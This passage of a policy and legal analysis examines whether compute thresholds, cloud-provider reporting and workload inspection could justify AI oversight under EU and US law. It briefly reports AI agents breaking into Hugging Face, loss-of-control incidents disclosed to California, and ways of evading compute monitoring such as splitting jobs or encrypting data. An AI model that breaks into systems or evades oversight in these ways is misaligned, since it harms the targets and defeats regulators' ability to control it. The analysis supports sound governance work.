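Estimates of r vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6 when the size of the model and its data stay the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60 from the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

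| Yearly gain | Source | Compute needed after two years | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

These estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach's leaves out gains from better data, while MIRI's depends on how its author weighted each level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence, finds that the requirement falls severalfold a year but describes the error bars as "almost comically wide". An official can safely say that a fixed threshold will go out of date, but not when, so she should give the court the range of estimates.

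The last column matters because 10^25 FLOP is the EU's threshold. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and training efficiency triples each year, the EU's rule would still cover new models with that ability for about two years. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, so almost any efficiency gain would put the next such model below it.

Cheaper chips add to the effect. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting enough chips for a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million, and that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years. After two years, reaching the same ability would cost about $4 million if efficiency tripled each year, and about $1 million if it grew sixfold each year.

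If the government keeps lowering the threshold as the cost of achieving an ability falls from $70 million to $1 million, the threshold will eventually cover start-ups and university laboratories, and a measure that burdens so many harmless projects is harder to justify. Lowering it makes sense if the aim is to find every model with a known dangerous ability. If the aim is only to find the first model with a new dangerous ability, the government can leave the threshold alone or even raise it. The regulator has to choose between these aims before setting the threshold, because the same evidence won't support both.

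### Better models without larger training runs

In early 2025 a regulator might have asked OpenAI to report any model trained with more compute than GPT-4.5. She would probably have missed GPT-5, which was better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on the later stages. In 2024 they found later-stage techniques for teaching a model to reason, with which they could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, two models each get $2 million of later training, but the one that uses the new techniques performs as well with $20 million of pre-training as the other does with $200 million.

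Epoch AI thought this was a temporary exception and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also counted only the final training run, and OpenAI may have used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. GPT-5 therefore shows that the best model isn't always the largest, but not that compute has stopped mattering. It also shows that a fixed threshold set well below the leading models is safer than one that applies only when a model sets a new compute record.

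A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it do more computation. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model made many attempts or reasoned for longer. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network 5% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a

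1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%

chance of succeeding at least once. This works for hacking because a computer can tell which attempt succeeded. It works much less well for making a virus, where every attempt takes weeks.

None of the training-compute thresholds that Ansari reviews accounts for this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of performance also include the compute spent on using a model. But nobody knows this amount before training, when the regulator wants a warning, and users can increase it at any time.

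A duty based on how many chips a customer rents would cover both training and use, but it would also cover every company that runs a popular chatbot. A limit on chips also goes out of date. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so a given amount of computing power could do, on average, about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

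Finally, using a published model requires no training run. Britain's cyber defence agency has estimated that downloadable models are four to six months behind the leading ones. The gap is longer for models small enough to run on a personal computer, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* projected that frontier abilities would be widely available in less than a year. Once that happens, a cloud provider can't tell the regulator anything about someone who runs such a model at home.

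### Which incidents would compute oversight have revealed?

One way to test whether evidence fits an oversight measure is to ask what officials would have seen in known incidents at each level of intrusion. The table does this for the Claude espionage campaign of 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face, assuming that the developers rented their chips. For comparison, it includes the Chinese companies that rented American chips in South-East Asia.

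| Level | Espionage with Claude | Attack on Hugging Face | Chinese companies renting chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report of a training run | Claude exists | OpenAI has a large unreleased model, if it was over the threshold | Little, unless the customer trains a very large model |
| 2. Customer's identity | Anthropic's name, but not the hackers' | OpenAI's name | Who the customer is |
| 3. Location of chips | Nothing useful | Nothing useful | Where the chips are |
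| 4. Usage records | Ordinary use of a model | Heavy use of a model, perhaps with odd activity on one cluster | How much the customer computes, and roughly for what |
| 5. Contents | The hackers' requests, if someone reads them in time | The agents' messages, if someone reads them in time | What the customer is working on |

The regulator's order would not have helped against the espionage campaign, because the hackers were Anthropic's customers. A cloud provider that reported every customer's name would have reported Anthropic, not the hackers. The attack on Hugging Face came from an already well-known developer. Customer names and chip locations are useful for finding companies that evade export controls, the problem American officials designed their recent rules to solve.

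Level 5 does best in the table, but only on the assumption that inspectors read the right material quickly. OpenAI had access to all the messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and still didn't stop them. A cloud provider's inspectors, who would have known less about the experiment, seem unlikely to have done better.

No one needed compute oversight to discover these incidents. Anthropic investigated its own users, Hugging Face examined its own records, and California learned of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents by questioning OpenAI. The incidents are therefore strong evidence for requiring developers to keep records and report what goes wrong, but weak evidence for monitoring compute. Officials might still have learned from a level 1 notice about the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, in time to ask OpenAI how it was testing the model.

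### Would something milder work as well?

A provider contesting the regulator's order will say that she should ask developers instead. They know what they are training and why, and they can report it without anyone else disclosing a customer's name. Suppose that ten companies are planning very large runs, that nine of them would report honestly, and that six, including the dishonest one, rent their chips. The regulator would learn of nine runs if developers had to report and only six if cloud providers did, but those six would include the dishonest company's run, which she most needs to know about.

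So her case for names depends on whether dishonest developers exist. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that secret training is extremely unlikely, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a lot to lose by lying to the government about it. If that's right, customer names add little. The regulator can reply that OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the incidents it disclosed to California. This shows that voluntary reports can be incomplete, but it doesn't show that a company would break a law requiring it to report a training run.

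She could also issue a milder version of her order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. She could require a customer's name only when that customer reaches, say, half the threshold. That would spare nearly everyone else and lose very little oversight, except when a customer splits a large job between several providers. Under the EU's strict necessity step, she would need a good reason to insist on more.

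Outside evaluators can test for the dangerous ability itself, so their results are much better evidence than a FLOP count. But they need a finished or partly finished model, and they have to know that it exists. A compute threshold is a milder measure than testing every new model, which the provider might suggest instead. Transformer argues that testing them all would mean thousands of expensive tests on models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that many start-ups couldn't afford them.

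Safeguards at the point of use act more directly on the danger, for example by refusing to help with an attack or by suspending a suspicious account. Ansari's *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how people use models, and finds that commercial providers already use the technology for 15 of them. But these measures work mainly when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. None is adequate against a hostile state that runs the model itself, and someone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards built into it.

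They aren't necessarily milder, either. Ansari notes that monitoring every question people ask a model affects their privacy more than monitoring training runs does. A notice about one training run reveals a company's plans, while a record of a chatbot's conversations could reveal the medical worries of a million people.

For most dangers, a government will want some of each. The legal question is narrower, because an alternative defeats a measure under the strict step only if it achieves the same aim equally well. Officials can't learn from a safeguard that a larger model is coming, so a safeguard doesn't replace a notice, though it may well remove the need to read customers' data.

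### Usage figures and customer content

Lu makes the most detailed legal argument about where oversight should stop, distinguishing usage figures, such as chips rented and hours used, from the code and data that customers store. The argument rests on two objections under American law, one from customers and one from providers.

#### The customer's objection: an unreasonable search

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and a search occurs when the government violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. People generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a telephone user had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers he dialled, because the phone company recorded them for its own purposes. Lu thinks compute usage data is similar, since providers need it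 for billing.

She thinks encrypted content is different because a customer who encrypts data and keeps the key has done something like locking a briefcase, and courts have often protected locked containers. The law professor Orin Kerr disagrees. He compares encryption to writing in a foreign language, which doesn't stop the government from translating a letter it has lawfully obtained. Even if Kerr is right, officials would first have to obtain the customer's files lawfully.

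The Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so it also matters why a provider looks at the data. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report images it knew about but not to look for them. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule similarly would not have turned cloud providers into government agents, because they would only have had to report training they knew about.

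A provider that must report what it knows, but doesn't have to look, has an incentive to avoid work by knowing as little as possible. If the government requires providers to look, their inspections become government searches.

#### The provider's objection: compelled speech

Providers could argue that a reporting duty forces them to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may compel a business to disclose information that is purely factual and uncontroversial if the burden isn't undue. A count of chip-hours should easily meet that test. A provider's view on whether a customer's model could help with a cyber attack is an opinion, so a court might apply a stricter test.

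Lu also argues, more ambitiously, that forcing a provider to write decryption software compels speech. Some courts have treated computer code as a form of expression, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have publicly promised to protect customers' data, so a forced backdoor would contradict those promises. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when a judge ordered it to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and no court settled the question.

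Her search argument is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on whether code is expressive. Courts distinguish expressive code from code that merely performs a function, and a judge could easily put a decryption tool in the second category.

#### How much the figures reveal

Lu concedes that the information that is easiest to collect may not be the information most closely related to risk. Level 4 shows the problem. Ansari's paper on hardware reports that software can identify AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It correctly flags 95 training runs, but also flags 5% of the other 9,900 jobs, or 495. Only

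95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

of the flagged jobs are training runs, and the software can't tell which of those are dangerous.

Better hardware might eventually reduce the conflict. Chips could count their own operations and report a total without revealing what they were computing. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a determined customer could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, the government can say that this milder alternative doesn't exist yet, but it would struggle to defend a more intrusive measure once it does.

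### A record for level 1: reporting large training runs

No court has ruled on the two duties examined here and under the next heading, so the conclusions about them are analysis, not settled law. The first duty requires developers to notify the government before they use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model.

The regulator should make a modest claim. She could say that new dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in very large models, that nobody can test for them before training, and that a notice gives officials time to arrange tests and warn potential victims. She doesn't need to claim that every large model is dangerous.

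| What she has to show | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Models already have a dangerous capability | GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network in 12 of 12 runs | Strong, for a small network without defenders |
| The danger exists outside simulations | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Strong that it happened, weak on severity |
| Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models | The relationship that Ho and colleagues measured | Moderate, with GPT-5 as an exception |
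| An early notice helps officials | The time a notice adds before others can copy the model | Plausible, but apparently nobody has published an example |

She should include the laboratory trial in which models barely helped novices, since a court will ask whether she considered the evidence against her. She should leave out expert predictions of a takeover within a year, because a duty this light can be justified without them and the other side could easily attack them.

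The time a notice adds is easy to estimate. Suppose training takes four months, the developer tests the model for two more, and an equally capable downloadable model appears five months after release. Officials who learn of the model on its release have five months to prepare, while officials notified at the start of training have eleven.

In the EU, the duty would have to pass the proportionality test, and *Pfizer* is a guide to how much evidence of danger is enough. The cyber results show that the risk is well beyond "purely hypothetical". The notice contributes to the aim, and none of the alternatives gives the same warning before training. The burden is small because companies already estimate their compute when planning and budgeting a run, although officials would have to keep the notices confidential. A developer's best objection is that the duty is inconsistent, because a small model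 trained on biological data could be dangerous but would not be covered. The regulator can answer that other rules can deal with small models, and that a measure doesn't have to catch every danger to be suitable.

In the United States, a developer might claim that the notice is compelled speech, and a court would then probably apply *Zauderer*. The size of a training run is a fact, and reporting it takes little work. Lu notes that the harm must be "potentially real[,] not purely hypothetical". This is close to the standard in *Pfizer*, so the same evidence should meet both. An agency would also need a statute authorizing it to demand notices.

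The compute threshold is the weakest part of the case for the duty, because nobody knows how soon more efficient training will let developers build dangerous models using less compute than the threshold. The duty should survive a challenge in both legal systems when it is new, but it will become harder to defend if officials never revise the threshold. The threshold also justifies only the notice. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, and Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures of risk should carry lighter duties. A government needs to test a model before restricting it.

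### A record for level 5: inspecting customers' workloads

Now suppose the regulator wants cloud providers to decrypt every large customer's code and data and search them for dangerous projects. She would have to claim that some customers will use rented chips to build dangerous models in secret, that inspectors would recognise these models from their contents, and that no less intrusive method would find them.

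| What she has to show | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Models can be dangerous | The same cyber tests and incidents | Strong |
| Cloud customers build dangerous models in secret | None of the incidents described so far is of this kind | Very weak |
| Inspection would identify them | Some training data, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses, would be a warning sign | Weak, because data rarely reveal what a model will be able to do |
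| Nothing milder would work | Most of the evidence points the other way | Very weak |

The evidence of danger is as good as it was for the notice, but it does little to justify inspecting customers' files. The Hugging Face attack came from a well-known developer whose staff could already read everything. A customer with something to hide could also encrypt the data separately before uploading it, as Lu points out, or divide the project into pieces. Inspectors would then mostly read the files of people who had not tried to avoid inspection.

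The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights must protect private life and communications at least as much as the European Convention on Human Rights does. In *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), Russia had ordered the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt the messages of a few people suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it couldn't do this without weakening encryption for everyone. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 of the Convention, even though terrorism is a proven danger and the authorities had named particular suspects. The regulator has no suspects, though she could argue that training data are less private than personal messages and that courts give states more leeway over business records. She would still fail the strict necessity step, because developer reports, usage figures and targeted investigations would find most of what she is looking for.

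In the United States, the regulator's best hope is the "special needs" doctrine, which sometimes allows searches without individual suspicion when the purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory drug and alcohol tests for railway workers after serious accidents. The government had identified at least 21 significant accidents, with 25 deaths, in which alcohol or drugs probably played a part. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for political candidates because nothing in the record showed that the danger was real and "not simply hypothetical". The regulator can prove AI is dangerous, but under *Skinner* she would need evidence of the specific problem the search is supposed to find. She has no evidence comparable to the 21 accidents, so her case is much closer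 to Georgia's.

The weakest part of her case is therefore the claim that secret projects exist and that milder measures would miss them. A general duty to inspect workloads would very probably fail in both legal systems on the evidence available in December 2026. Better tests of what models can do wouldn't change that, but a documented case might, if a customer had trained a dangerous model on rented chips without anything unusual appearing in the developer reports and usage figures.

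An order can also be limited to one customer. Suppose a provider's records show that a shell company is approaching 10^26 FLOP and has filed no notice, and a former employee says the company is training a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses. The regulator could take this evidence to a judge and ask for access to that company's data. The judge could direct the order to the company itself, which holds the encryption keys, so the provider wouldn't have to weaken anyone else's encryption.
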